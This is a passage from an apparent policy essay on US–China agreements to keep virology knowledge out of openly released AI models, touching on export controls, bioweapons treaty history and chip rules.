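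This calculation assumes that governments recognise the danger and can't shield their own people from it. There is some sign that Beijing recognises it. Its October proposal would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, which the commerce ministry said would protect the health of all humanity, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry also called for talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and loss of control. But the proposed ban covers laboratory techniques, and the AI entries that Akin lists include malicious code but not knowledge of pathogens. A Chinese developer could apparently still publish a model with expert knowledge of virology.

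Countries sometimes break promises even when they share an interest in keeping them. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, then secretly ran an enormous programme for two decades. A promise to filter open models would be easier to check, because anyone can download the weights and test them. Inspectors could not test a secret model in a military laboratory, but terrorists would not have access to it either.

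Chip controls may make such a promise harder to get. The United States issued its November rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and American officials expected Beijing to respond after the visit. A government that wants both a longer lead and a common rule on virology may have to decide how much of the lead to give up to get the rule.

An international agreement to limit releases should be narrow. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop all releases of capable models, they would reduce the danger of pandemics but leave the best AI with two governments and the companies they control. A newspaper or a tax office that runs its own model would lose little if that model lacked knowledge of virology.
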